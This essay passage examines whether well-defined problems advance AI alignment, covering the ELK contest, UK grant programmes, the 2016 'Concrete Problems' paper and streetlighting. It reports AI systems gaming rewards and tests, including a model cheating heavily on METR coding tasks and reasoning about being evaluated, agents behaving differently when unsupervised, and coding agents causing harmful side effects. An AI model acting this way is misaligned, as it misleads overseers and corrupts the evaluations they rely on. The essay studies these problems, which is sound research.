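Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, disputed the idea that academics are especially good at solving defined problems. His main example was mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what computations a trained neural network performs. He thought the problem had been well defined for at least two years, yet Chris Olah and his collaborators at OpenAI and Anthropic had made a disproportionate share of the progress. He also pointed out that companies and governments, not academic groups, build rockets and ultra-precise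 telescope mirrors. The technology industry likewise now develops most of the important components of the leading language models, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*.

Sevilla replied that interpretability includes more than Olah's branch, and that academics had produced SHAP and LIME, two widely used methods for estimating how much each input contributed to a model's decision. He also guessed that mathematicians would be a hundred times better than existing researchers at alignment's mathematical problems if those problems became popular in universities. But he accepted that he should have written about academia and industry together.

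His more interesting claim was that academia and industry keep advancing even when many of their people are mediocre, whereas the small alignment community depended on a few exceptional people and would produce a lot of nonsense if it tried to grow. If he is right, one benefit of concrete problems is that a large group can work on them even if not everyone in it has excellent judgement.

Byrnes objected to universities more than to defined problems, and his own example is mildly encouraging about defined problems, since people made progress on interpretability once they had a clear one. He favoured persuading talented academics to work on alignment and thought they should then work wherever suited the project. But he warned that some ways of spending money would recruit nobody. A funder can judge a particular project by a particular professor on its merits. If the funder instead endows a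 chair in artificial general intelligence (AGI) safety, the university may take the money and mention "AGI safety" in its press releases while its professors carry on as before.

### The ELK contest

Concrete problems might attract more people, attract more capable people, or speed up progress, and any one of these can happen without the others. For example, hundreds of newcomers might all have the same idea, and one good recruit might contribute more than all of them.

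In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) held a contest that gives some evidence on all three. It was about ELK, the problem of getting honest answers about the diamond in the vault. Under the rules in ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, an entrant could win at least $5,000 by describing a training method that survived every counterexample ARC had listed, even if a new counterexample would defeat it. ARC would pay $50,000 for a method it hadn't considered, if the method looked promising enough or defeating it took a new idea.

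Contestants didn't need credentials or a job in the field. ARC encouraged "dumb questions", offered to comment on rough outlines when it had time, and wrote that a major purpose of the contest was to help people understand the problem well enough to start contributing. A month after the contest closed, PabloAMC asked for something similar, but with publication as the reward instead of money.

The contest drew a large response for such a dense technical problem. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports 30 proposals from 25 people by mid-January and $70,000 in prizes. By the time the contest closed in February, the center had received 197 proposals. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each, for a total of $274,000.

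The AI Alignment Prize, an older contest that ran from 2017 to 2019, rewarded good work on alignment in general and drew 40, 37, 12 and 10 entries in its four rounds. The better-defined contest drew more. But it also offered more money, and the alignment community had grown by then, so the definition of the problem may explain only part of the difference.

There were fewer distinct ideas than entries. The quality of the proposals surprised ARC, and some contained tricks or counterexamples that were new to it, but most explored approaches it had already considered. Its list of the main successful approaches has 29 credits for individuals or teams, 16 of them for the same approach.

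That approach rewarded the reporter when its answers helped a second AI with a task. A reporter that only repeats what a human viewer would believe seems to give the second AI little useful information, while an honest one tells it what really happened. ARC objected that a dishonest reporter could encode useful information in its choice of words. Some contestants tried to prevent this by allowing only a few possible answers and checking them for consistency. ARC then described a reporter that could still hide information in its answers about things no other question covers, such as events on the dark side of the moon.

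The largest prize in the first round, $20,000, went to Sam Marks, the only person ARC credits with a proposal based on continuity. Suppose a thief puts a screen in front of the camera that shows the diamond still in place. On the first attempt the screen takes a second to go up, on the next half a second, and so on, until on the tenth it goes up between two frames and a viewer sees nothing unusual. An honest reporter would give almost the same answers about the ninth and tenth attempts. One that imitates the viewer would say that the diamond was missing on the first nine attempts and safe on the tenth. So training could penalise a reporter whose answers jump when the world has hardly changed.

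ARC's counterexample was a system that stores what it knows as a list of sentences. Inserting the word "not" barely changes the list but reverses the meaning, so an honest reporter's answers would also change sharply. Someone outside ARC had a good idea and soon learned precisely why it wasn't enough. PabloAMC expected concrete problems to bring this quick feedback, although here it came from ARC's own researchers and not from academic referees.

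The contest also took a good deal of those researchers' judgement. ARC apologised for having made "many fuzzy judgment calls" and for applying slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest. The problem was precise enough for outsiders to attempt, but ARC still had to mark the answers, which used the expert time that Gloor described as scarce.

No ELK prize exceeded $20,000, so apparently nothing met ARC's standard for the $50,000 award. ARC had a counterexample or another objection to each of the main approaches, and it didn't single out any entry as one to build on.

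The better evidence for the contest is one of its winners, Jacob Hilton, who won $10,000 for a proposal of his own and shared $5,000 with Holly Mandel for another. *ARC is hiring theoretical researchers*, a later job advertisement, lists him as one of three permanent members of ARC's theory team, along with Christiano and Mark Xu. He is now ARC's executive director, according to *Jacob Hilton*, a profile on the website of MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers. His doctorate was in set theory, a branch of pure mathematics, so he resembles the mathematician Sevilla hoped to attract.

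However, Hilton had worked at OpenAI since 2018, as Transformer reports, and had researched training models with human feedback there. If the contest influenced his move, it brought a good researcher to ARC from a related job, which is useful but doesn't make the field larger. Some of the other successful contestants were insiders too. Abram Demski worked at MIRI, and Holden Karnofsky, whose first-round proposals would have earned $15,000, was ineligible because he sat on ARC's board. Skade, the critic of simplified problems, was also a successful contestant, so he apparently found this problem worth his time.

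### Lists and grants

At the end of 2022, the mechanistic interpretability researcher Neel Nanda tried something more open-ended with "200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability", a series of posts that grades research problems by difficulty so that beginners can find one to start on. Anyone can use it without applying, which keeps it inexpensive but makes its effect hard to measure. A count of published solutions would miss people who learned from a problem and then worked on something else, and people who tried one and gave up. It also matters who gives up if the alignment researcher John Wentworth is right that the field tends to keep people who choose more tractable problems.

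The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, a grant programme, opened on 30 July 2025 and took applications for six weeks, according to the Institute's *How to apply*. Its two overall aims were to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even if they attempt them, and to design systems that don't attempt them in the first place. An economist couldn't work directly on either aim, so in *Our priority research areas* the Institute organised its agenda as sets of questions for particular disciplines and advised readers to go straight to their own. It said it did this because it wanted "the best and the brightest across many fields" to contribute. It also welcomed projects on problems outside the agenda.

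The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The Institute assessed each one for relevance, feasibility, innovation, practical use and the team's ability, and invited 101 applicants to submit full proposals. It helped them improve their plans before expert review, and announced 60 grants in February 2026. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* adds that the 60 projects come from 8 countries.

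Some of the successful applicants are the sort of senior academics PabloAMC had in mind. Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are economists who study how rules and information affect people's behaviour. They and their colleagues plan to apply this to AI systems. One of their questions is what happens when designers can choose what a system remembers and forgets, since nobody can do that to the people in an ordinary economic model.

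At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are working on the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a model during training. Existing optimisers can produce strong models, but it is hard to predict which of many possible solutions they will reach. Silverstein helped develop one whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution, and the project will test whether it works at a meaningful scale and can steer training away from misaligned solutions. A well-stated question could bring in people with these skills, who might have had no idea what to do about "AI alignment" in general.

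The 800 applications are still weak evidence that the wording of the problem attracted researchers. Grants ran from £50,000 to £1 million, and the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* also lists free computing power and help from an experienced alignment researcher. Many academics would apply for that support on any subject they could plausibly connect to their own. Byrnes's warning about press releases applies here, though the Institute reduced the danger by judging individual projects and rejecting most of them. Not all of the applicants were new to the subject, either. One grant went to LawZero, a nonprofit that Yoshua Bengio had founded to design safe AI systems.

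It may also be hard to keep the people the field has attracted. In February the Institute planned to open another round in the summer. It later said on its website that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, though it expected to run other academic grants. A professor who came for a well-defined problem and a grant can easily return to her old subject when the grant ends. The first grants are less than a year old, so it is too early to judge research progress.

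### The missing comparison

The field as a whole has grown, but it would probably have grown without any lists of concrete problems. In *AI in 2025*, Gleave (2025) describes an "explosion of interest" in alignment since the release of ChatGPT. His organisation, FAR.AI, runs a series of alignment workshops, and the largest so far, in December 2025, drew more than 300 people. Attendance at a single event depends partly on whom the organisers invite and doesn't measure how many people work on alignment.

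ChatGPT made many people worry about AI who hadn't before. *We Should Prepare for a Larger Representation of Academia in AI Safety* predicts that academia's share of the field will grow for this reason alone. Most people who become interested in AI safety research will already be in universities, because that is where most research happens, and new funders will mostly pay for academic research because that is the normal thing to do. If this is right, the economists might have come anyway, and the Institute's agenda mainly gave them something to work on.

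To separate these explanations, a funder could advertise the same grants in two ways, sending some departments a general invitation to work on alignment and others a list of defined problems. The money, deadline and publicity would be the same. If the list brought in more applications, concrete problems do attract more people. To find out whether they also attract better people, reviewers could score the proposals without knowing which advertisement the applicants had seen, and check a few years later who was still working on alignment.

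The Institute may already have some of the data for a cruder version. Its agenda describes the subproblems in some areas much more fully than in others.

The UK AI Security Institute explains that the difference mostly reflects what its staff and collaborators happened to have worked on, not which areas matter most. The Institute could therefore check whether the fuller descriptions drew more proposals, or better ones, from people who had never worked on alignment. The comparison would not be conclusive, because the areas with fuller descriptions probably already had more researchers.

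Neither comparison would be enough to measure progress, because someone would still have to judge which of the resulting papers had made dangerous systems less likely.

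## What came of the five "concrete problems" of 2016?

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), the best-known attempt to divide AI safety into pieces, offered machine-learning researchers five problems they could start experimenting on immediately. Its six authors came from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. They included Paul Christiano, who later led the work on ELK, and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic.

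Much of the public discussion of AI accidents at the time concerned superintelligent machines with badly chosen goals. Amodei and colleagues thought people could discuss accidents usefully without such scenarios, which tended to produce speculation and little precision. They preferred to focus on faults that could already occur in ordinary machine learning, and expected these to matter more as systems became more capable and autonomous. MIRI had taken nearly the opposite approach, starting from a hypothetical computer the size of Jupiter.

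An accident, in the paper's sense, begins with a designer who has a task in mind, perhaps only informally. The system that the designer builds then does something harmful and unexpected. The running example is an imaginary robot that cleans an office:

- Side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because that is the quickest way across the room.
- Reward hacking: the robot gets its reward for seeing no mess, so it switches off its own vision.
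- Scalable oversight: the robot should throw away sweet wrappers and put stray phones aside, but nobody has time to answer a question about every object it finds.
- Safe exploration: while trying out ways to mop, the robot puts a wet mop into an electrical socket.
- Distributional shift: the robot learned its job on factory floors, and uses the same harsh chemicals in the office.

None of these problems is yet concrete enough for a neutral referee to score. Two referees could argue at length about whether a robot copes well with a new building. The paper sketched experiments for each problem, and researchers at DeepMind built many of the first tests the following year. In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) made nine small games that they hoped would grow into a shared test suite, like ImageNet in image recognition.

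Each game is played on a grid of at most ten by ten squares. An agent moves one square at a time and learns by trial and error to collect points, called reward, a method known as reinforcement learning. In five of the games, the reward differs from a second score, hidden from the agent, that measures what the designers want. An agent that earns a high reward but a low hidden score has done as it was told without doing what the designers meant. The suite covers four of the five problems, leaving out scalable oversight because Leike and colleagues found it harder to express on a grid.

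### Side effects

A designer who worries about the vase can deduct points for breaking it, but nobody will think of everything in an office that a robot could damage. Amodei and colleagues therefore suggested a general penalty for changing the environment, which one designer could work out and others could reuse for quite different tasks.

Change is hard to measure. If the penalty grows with the difference between the room now and the room at the start, the robot will also try to stop other people from moving things. It is better to compare the room with how it would have been if the robot had done nothing, but doing nothing can be harmful, such as when the robot is carrying a heavy box. The measured change can also depend on how the designer describes the room. For example, a spinning fan can be described as constant change or as the room staying the same.

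In the gridworld version, a box stands between the agent and its goal. The short route pushes the box somewhere the agent can't move it back from, while a longer route leaves it movable. The hidden score deducts 5 points if the box ends up against a wall and 10 if it ends up in a corner. Leike and colleagues tried two standard learning programs, A2C and Rainbow. Both earned the reward without accounting for what happened to the box, as the researchers expected, since neither had a mechanism for dealing with the problem.

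Researchers then designed penalties that did better. One of them, the subject of *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018), applies when an agent makes situations harder to get back to. Another, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent an unrelated goal and asks how well it could still pursue that goal. In simplified form:

penalised reward = reward − λ × | value of the unrelated goal after the action − its value after doing nothing |

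The number λ sets the weight of the penalty. The idea is that an action with large effects, such as smashing the vase, will probably change how well the agent could achieve many goals, including ones that people care about but forgot to write down.

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, tested this in SafeLife, a game based on Conway's Game of Life, where cells live and die by simple rules. SafeLife is much harder than the box puzzle. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) explains that the gridworlds are a few fixed boards with one immediate side effect each, whereas SafeLife generates its levels at random and a small disturbance can spread chaotically. To the researchers' surprise, a single randomly generated goal was enough for the agent to finish its tasks while avoiding many side effects.

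That was progress on the problem as stated, but it didn't lead directly to anything developers could put into a product. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) judged that impact penalties worked only in fairly simple settings such as gridworlds, partly because they require the agent to observe the state of its surroundings, which an agent on the internet can't do.

The 2016 paper illustrated negative side effects with a robot that knocks over a vase. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) studies the same problem in coding agents, which are language models that can run commands on a computer. An agent may complete an innocent request but also delete unrelated files or weaken access controls, which the benchmark calls "harmful success". This damage is harder to notice than a box stuck in the corner of a gridworld, because a user whose program now works has little reason to look for it.

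*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) tried a side-effect penalty on language-model agents that do favours for each other, where a favour could harm an absent team. Among the favours designed as traps, the share that caused harm fell from 43.9% to 24.1%. The agents also granted fewer favours (70.5%, down from 77.5%), so they became safer partly by helping less. An automatic check that reported downstream errors showed more promise, because it could help the agents keep granting favours but choose safer ways to do so. Both remedies needed someone to specify what counted as harm to the absent team, which a general penalty was supposed to make unnecessary.

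### Reward hacking

A reward usually stands in for something that the designer can't measure directly. An office might tend to be cleaner when the robot uses more bleach, but if the designer rewards the robot for using bleach, it may pour the bleach down the drain. Amodei and colleagues identified several other sources of the problem, including bugs in the program that computes the reward and agents that tamper with it. They thought developers could often find and correct such faults in the simple systems of 2016 without much harm, but expected this to get harder as tasks became longer and rewards more complicated.

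Leike and colleagues made two games to test for reward hacking. In one, a boat earns 3 points whenever it enters an arrow square in the right direction, while a hidden score counts its progress around the track. In the other, an agent earns points for every tomato plant that looks watered, and can step into a bucket that makes them all look watered. Both learning programs they tested moved back and forth over an arrow in the first game and stood in the bucket in the second.

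Leike and colleagues themselves asked how an agent is supposed to know that the bucket isn't a clever sprinkler system. Nothing in the reward distinguishes cheating from ingenuity, so a solution would have to get the designer's intention from somewhere else. They also had reason to expect the problem to last. An agent that copes badly with a changed environment loses reward, so training pushes it to improve, but when an agent gains reward by exploiting a flaw, training reinforces the exploit.

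That is roughly what has happened with coding models. Gui (2026) reports in *Coding or Cheating?* that developers train them in environments made from real software projects and reward them when a set of tests passes. On hard problems, the models often find an existing answer instead of working one out. Gui built an environment that couldn't leak the answer, and nearly every model tested still looked for it, mostly on the hardest problems. Gui thinks the models learned this shortcut in training environments that did leak answers, and that it isn't a sign of intelligence. But Gui tested finished models, so this explanation of where the habit came from is an inference.

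This work still uses a pair of scores, as the gridworlds did. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) trains models with a lenient checker and uses a strict one only for auditing. The difference between the two pass rates shows how much of the apparent success is unearned.

Cheating rates vary widely by model and task. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) tested 13 models and found rates from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Closing off obvious loopholes removed nearly 88% of the cheating without reducing the models' success at their tasks, so careful engineering, one of the 2016 suggestions, does help. But models that hardly ever cheated on the standard tasks did so more often on harder versions. Penalties also have limits. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026), restraints added during training slowed or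 narrowed the search for loopholes but did not change the model's objective.

By the summer of 2026, cheating was frequent enough to spoil a measurement of what a model could do. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's "time horizon". This is the length of task, in terms of how long it takes a person, that the model completes half of the time. In Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test consists of more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. When METR gave its tasks to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same standard setup. It counted a run as cheating if the model exploited a bug in the test or used a strategy that the task prohibited. The estimate depended on what METR did with those runs:

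| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | more than 270 hours | beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

Counting the runs as failures may understate the model's ability, since it might have completed some of the tasks honestly. Counting them as successes credits it with work it didn't do, and leaving them out removes all the data on several of the most informative long tasks. METR didn't consider any of the numbers robust. It relied on other benchmark results and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was probably not far ahead of its rivals.

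Cheating is easy to detect in the boat race because the designers wrote the hidden score and can read it directly. METR had to find the cheating first and then decide how to count it, and it thinks the wording of the instructions may affect how much cheating occurs. Toy games show that an agent can depart from what its designer intended, but only in settings where somebody can tell when this has happened.

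Amodei and colleagues had suggested leaving a few deliberate weaknesses in a system as trip wires, with an alarm if the agent used one. They warned that a capable agent might see through the trap and do its damage less obviously. METR has a similar worry. It found it somewhat reassuring that the model misbehaved so openly, since a company that catches open cheating would probably catch worse things too. If a later model misbehaves much less, METR says it could become more concerned, because the model might have learned to avoid detection. This makes reward hacking a difficult thing to hill-climb on. (AI agents that do alignment research for a score have the same opportunities to cheat.)

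### Scalable oversight

The oversight problem of 2016 was mainly that careful evaluation takes too long. The designer would like to reward the robot according to how happy the user would be after inspecting the office for several hours. No one can spend that long on every training example, so training has to use quick checks, such as whether any dirt is visible.

Amodei and colleagues proposed studying agents that must always perform well even though they see their reward only some of the time. A first experiment could use a simple control task, such as balancing a pole, with the reward visible in a random 10% of attempts. The next could use Atari games. One method they suggested was to train a separate model to predict the missing rewards.

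Christiano, Leike, Amodei and three others published a version of that method in 2017. People compared pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour and chose the better one. A model learned to predict their choices, and the agent trained on those predictions. Agents learned to play Atari games and move simulated robots this way, although people judged less than 1% of the agents' behaviour. Developers later used much the same method to train chatbots.

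This is the clearest case of work on a listed problem leading to a deployed system. Commercial usefulness probably helped a good deal, since a chatbot that people rate highly is also a better product. Amodei and colleagues had expected solutions to this problem to be useful for reinforcement learning in general, regardless of their effect on safety.

"Scalable oversight" later came to mean a harder problem. In the 2016 example, the user could judge the office correctly given a few hours. ELK and weak-to-strong training both deal with systems whose work people may misjudge however long they look, so the few reliable judgements that the pole-balancing experiment starts from may not exist. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) brings back the side-effect penalty to address this problem. It replaces the agent's estimates of unrelated goals with scores from any source, and adjusts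 the weight λ as the system runs to guarantee a limit on how often violations occur. The guarantee still relies on the scores picking out the right violations.

### Safe exploration

An agent that learns by trial and error sometimes has to try actions whose results it can't predict. Engineers can program an agent flying a helicopter to climb whenever it gets too close to the ground. Such rules work when only a few things can go wrong and the engineers know what they are. Amodei and colleagues thought such rules would fail for something like a power grid, and asked for a varied set of toy environments with dangers that a clever agent could foresee.

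Leike and colleagues built a test in which a robot that isn't waterproof has to reach a goal on an island while staying dry, even as it learns. The robot always knows its distance from the water. Both programs learned the route, but only after stepping into the water more than 100 times. Neither had a way to treat the distance as a limit, so both ignored it.

OpenAI put far more work into this problem. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built Safety Gym, in which simulated robots cross cluttered rooms whose layout changes every time. The suite has 18 environments for measuring safety and keeps the reward separate from a count of unsafe contacts, called the cost. The agent has to solve

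maximise expected reward, subject to expected cost ≤ d

where the designer chooses the limit d. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) explains the advantage with a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the designer fixes the fine in advance and the trips pay well enough, reckless driving is profitable. Under the new rule, the designer picks an acceptable rate of collisions and the training procedure raises the fine until the car meets it.

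In the first results, two methods nearly stayed within the limit but earned only 24% and 33% of the reward that an unrestricted agent earned. A third earned 78%, but its excess over the limit was still 59% of the unrestricted agent's.

Ray and colleagues also addressed the objection that constraints only move the alignment problem, since someone still has to write down the right ones. They replied that people could teach constraints by example, as they teach rewards, and that constraints should carry over between tasks better than rewards do. For example, "Don't hit anyone" applies whatever the robot is building. This answer is reasonable for factory robots, where people broadly agree on what an injury is, but it works less well in the case of the bleach and the bucket.

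OpenAI hoped that developers would measure a system's safety as routinely as its accuracy, and that governments might base standards on the results. Safe exploration instead became part of an active research field with its own priorities. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) lists the gridworlds and Safety Gym among the field's benchmarks, and credits such benchmarks with helping the field move towards real-world uses.

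Ray and colleagues had expected more training to happen directly in the real world, because simulations of people and complex systems would never be good enough. But the coding models Gui describes train in purpose-built environments. The damage an agent can do while exploring then depends on how well its developers have sealed the environment. Another danger is that the agent will find a loophole while exploring and keep using it afterwards.

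### Distributional shift

A system may meet conditions in use that differ from those in its training. Amodei and colleagues worried most about systems that stay confident when these conditions lead them to make errors, such as a speech recogniser that wrongly transcribes an unfamiliar accent. They proposed the challenge of training a recogniser on ordinary recordings so that its confidence would also match its accuracy on noisy and accented speech. Statisticians and machine-learning researchers had worked for years on related topics such as transfer learning and covariate shift, so safety researchers were joining a field that also had many uses outside safety.

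In the gridworld test, agents train on a board with a bridge across a lake of lava, and the researchers then move the bridge by one square. Reaching the goal is worth 50 points, minus one for each step. But after a million training steps, Rainbow averaged −72.5 on the new board and A2C averaged −78.5. Some agents ran straight at the lava, and others bumped into the same wall until time ran out.

For language models in 2026, one shift that matters is from test conditions to use outside tests. A mild example is the models in *Reward Hacking Benchmark* that behaved well until the tasks got harder. A more serious possibility is that a model recognises the change. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about being in an evaluation. The agent on the lava board can't recognise a change in this way, and moving the bridge only confuses it.

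Another of Leike and colleagues' games comes closer. A shortcut carries a penalty of 30 points only if a supervisor is present, and the agent can see whether one is. Both learning programs took the shortcut when the supervisor was away. Leike and colleagues compare this with diesel cars that ran differently when they detected an emissions test. The speech challenge called for methods that help a system report its uncertainty, but these would do little about a system that can reliably detect whether a supervisor is present and behaves differently when one isn't.

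### Accidents with organisational causes

All five problems are about what a system learns or what its designer tells it to do. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Dobbe (2024) compared three of them (safe exploration, side effects and scalable oversight) with real-world failures and found that much of the trouble had other causes.

In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. The software hadn't identified her as a pedestrian because she was crossing away from a crosswalk. A safety driver was supposed to step in but had been looking at her phone during the trip. As a safeguard against inattention, Uber's managers could review how the drivers behaved, but they rarely did so. Federal investigators criticised the company's "inadequate safety culture".

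Two years earlier, a Tesla on Autopilot had driven into a truck in Florida. The car was interruptible in the technical sense, since the driver could have overridden the system at any time, but he relied on it too much to be ready to intervene. Raji and Dobbe argue that in both crashes a safety feature existed and people didn't use it properly.

Raji and Dobbe also discuss Netflix, which released viewing records for a contest to improve its recommendations and faced a lawsuit over privacy. They use this case to argue that a company may knowingly benefit from something that harms other people, which "unintended side effect" describes poorly. In another of their cases, IBM's Watson system at a cancer centre in Texas learned from treatment guidelines and journal articles because privacy law kept it from patients' records. Its advice was often too general to help doctors. The centre spent $62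 million on the project over five years.

The simplest reply is that the 2016 paper was about accidents in machine learning and didn't claim to cover everything. It named privacy, fairness and policy as important neighbouring topics. The technical failures were also real. If Uber's software had recognised a person crossing outside a crosswalk, the driver's use of a phone wouldn't have mattered. This looks like distributional shift, one of the two problems that Raji and Dobbe didn't re-examine.

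I don't think this reply fully answers them, and their complaint isn't only about what one paper covered.

Newcomers also learn from a list of problems what sort of evidence to bring. *Whose Safety?* (2026) examined 2,182 safety papers from 2020 to 2025 and found that 93.8% relied on automated metrics, compared with 68.5% of papers on AI ethics. Few of the safety papers studied deployed systems or the people affected by them. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) makes a similar argument in response to the International AI Safety Report.

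Organisational failures can be concrete problems too. For example, two referees could count how often Uber's managers checked on their drivers and agree on the number. But a machine-learning researcher with a simulator can't answer questions like this.

METR's report shows how the two kinds of cause combine. METR credits the discovery of GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour partly to OpenAI's decisions as a company. OpenAI monitored its internal use of the model, told METR about incidents, and avoided training the model on its written reasoning, since that might have taught it to hide its intentions. OpenAI also had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on confidential information, and METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. A better technical method for detecting reward hacking would still need a company willing to use it and report the results.

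### How much the list changed

The paper has been influential. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) calls it a landmark, and *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) still uses the cleaning robot to explain AI safety. Other researchers used the tests that followed. *Parenting* (2019), for example, used the gridworlds to try out a method for learning safely from human input. Some of the influence came from the authors pursuing the programme themselves. Amodei worked on Safety Gym, and he and Christiano both worked on learning from human preferences.

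It is much harder to say whether any of this made AI systems safer sooner. Safe exploration and distributional shift already had large literatures in 2016. Companies had commercial reasons to train models on human ratings, and developers would have noticed a coding model faking its results whatever the problem was called. Ten years of work on reward hacking didn't prevent the trouble with GPT-5.6 Sol, but nobody knows how much worse it would have been without that work.

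Topics left off the list offer a rough comparison. Amodei and colleagues mentioned transparency only among the related problems at the end of their paper. Under the name interpretability, it accounted for 34.9% of the safety papers in *Whose Safety?*, more than any other topic. Olah, one of the 2016 authors, did much to build that field, even though it was not one of the five problems.

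## What is lost when research is organised around scores and prizes?

The growth of interpretability shows that a list of problems isn't enough to determine what people work on. Researchers also need jobs, grants and publications, and the people who award these have to judge the work. A score or a prize makes that easier, because even someone outside the subject can see who did well.

Critics worry that scores and prizes draw researchers towards problems that give quick results, and lead them to care more about the score than about what it was supposed to measure. Some also worry that certain questions go unasked because no score could answer them. These losses have different causes, and the evidence for some is much better than for others.

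### Why researchers drift towards easier problems

Alignment researchers use the word "streetlighting" for working on what is easy to make progress on rather than on what matters most. The word refers to an old joke about a drunk man who loses his keys in a park but looks for them under a streetlight because that is where the light is.

The alignment researcher John Wentworth retold the streetlight joke in a 2024 essay, *The Field of AI Alignment*, which he called a postmortem. He had hoped alignment would acquire a paradigm and then progress much faster. By 2024 he thought a paradigm had partly formed, but around problems that were easy to work on. He takes this as given, links to arguments elsewhere, and apologises to the many researchers who will think him unfair. The essay itself explains how a field could end up streetlighting without anybody intending it.

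Wentworth describes two new researchers, Alice and Bob, who each get funding for a few months. Alice works on ELK, the problem of getting honest answers from a model that knows more than its overseers. Bob works on debate, a proposal in which two AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge. Alice comes to understand much better why ELK is hard, correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere, and moves to technical governance. Bob has some small but tangible outputs, so he carries on, and funders keep paying him. Wentworth thinks Bob has made no progress on anything likely to be a bottleneck, but Bob's outputs are easy to see, and it is very hard to measure how much a piece of research helps humanity survive.

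Some invented numbers show how strong this effect can be. Suppose 50 people start on a hard problem and 50 on an easier one. In any year, a person working on the hard problem has a 10% chance of producing a result that funders can see, and a person working on the easier problem has a 70% chance. Anyone who ends a year without a result leaves. After one year, we would expect 5 people to remain on the hard problem and 35 on the easier one. After two years, the expected numbers are

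hard problem: 50 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.5

easier problem: 50 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 24.5

The field started out evenly divided and now has 98% of its people on the easier problem, although nobody was lazy or changed their mind about which problem matters more. Wentworth grants that the easier problem could be the right one to work on, but the calculation doesn't include the importance of either problem, so people would move to the easier one even if it were useless.

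The outcome depends a lot on how long funders will wait. If each person had three years to produce a single visible result, about 27% of those on the hard problem would succeed (1 − 0.9³) and about 97% of those on the easier one (1 − 0.3³). That would leave about 14 people on the hard problem and 49 on the easier one. Readers who replied to the essay complained about short grants, some lasting only six months, and one wanted a few newcomers to get a year or two of unconditional funding instead.

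Alice left because a few months of work on ELK rarely produce anything to show a funder, not because the problem was vague, since it is fairly concrete. The 2022 ELK contest partly corrected this lack of reward by paying for proposals that survived the known counterexamples, even if someone then found a new one that broke them. So a prize can also attract people to a hard problem, if the organisers will pay for good attempts that fail.

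A similar process may operate across science. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (2026) cites Smaldino and McElreath (2016), who described the spread of bad science as natural selection driven by incentives. It also cites more recent work finding that AI makes individual scientists more productive while their combined output clusters around established topics. Both suggest that researchers can improve their own records in ways that harm their field, though neither is about alignment.

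Wentworth thinks selection also affects which theories companies adopt. Suppose the head of an AI company wants to win the race to build very capable systems but also needs a safety strategy. He meets two experts. One believes alignment is so difficult that nobody should be racing, and the other holds views that could be stretched to justify racing. The company will probably adopt the second expert's views, perhaps in a form even friendlier to racing.

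Wentworth also sees newcomers turn to easier problems before any funder has judged them, so selection is only part of his explanation. His example is Carol, who is also reading about ELK. She realises that tampering with the sensors can make a problem undetectable, which removes the feedback that researchers normally learn from. She briefly wonders whether one could manage without accurate sensor feedback, and Wentworth thinks this is the first time she has considered the real problem. But she can't see how to begin, and within seconds she flinches away and goes back to something easier. She might later justify this by saying that the full problem is impossible without a simplifying assumption, or that her work is only meant to help with near-term systems, which will then solve the rest.

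This account is harder to test than the one about selection. Wentworth says someone who is flinching will always find another rationalisation if you argue them out of the first. But a person with a good reason to simplify a problem would say much the same things as Carol. OpenAI's weak-to-strong experiments were also an easier version of a hard problem, and the team said openly which difficulties they had left out. A better sign of flinching might be that a researcher never returns to the difficulty she dropped.

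Readers of the essay disagreed about whether people behave like Carol. One doubted it, because researchers who point out a new difficulty usually earn respect. Another, who had met 100 to 200 people in AI safety over about two years, thought the vast majority were doing comfortable, tractable work. That is only one person's impression, and it doesn't show why those people chose the work.

### Replies to Wentworth

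One reader agreed that most practical alignment work was streetlighting, or studying what is easy to study rather than what matters most, but didn't think the whole field was misdirected. This reader compared it with early work on language models. For years, some language and vision specialists insisted that neural networks only matched surface patterns and that making them larger was no progress towards real understanding, a position that has become much harder to defend.

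Wentworth answered that he was bothered that the most popular work in alignment was bad. Bad work in general didn't bother him, he said, since most work in any field is bad. The reader replied that popularity had been a poor guide in language model research too, where many academics disliked GPT-2 and hardly anyone noticed an important early paper on how models improve with scale.

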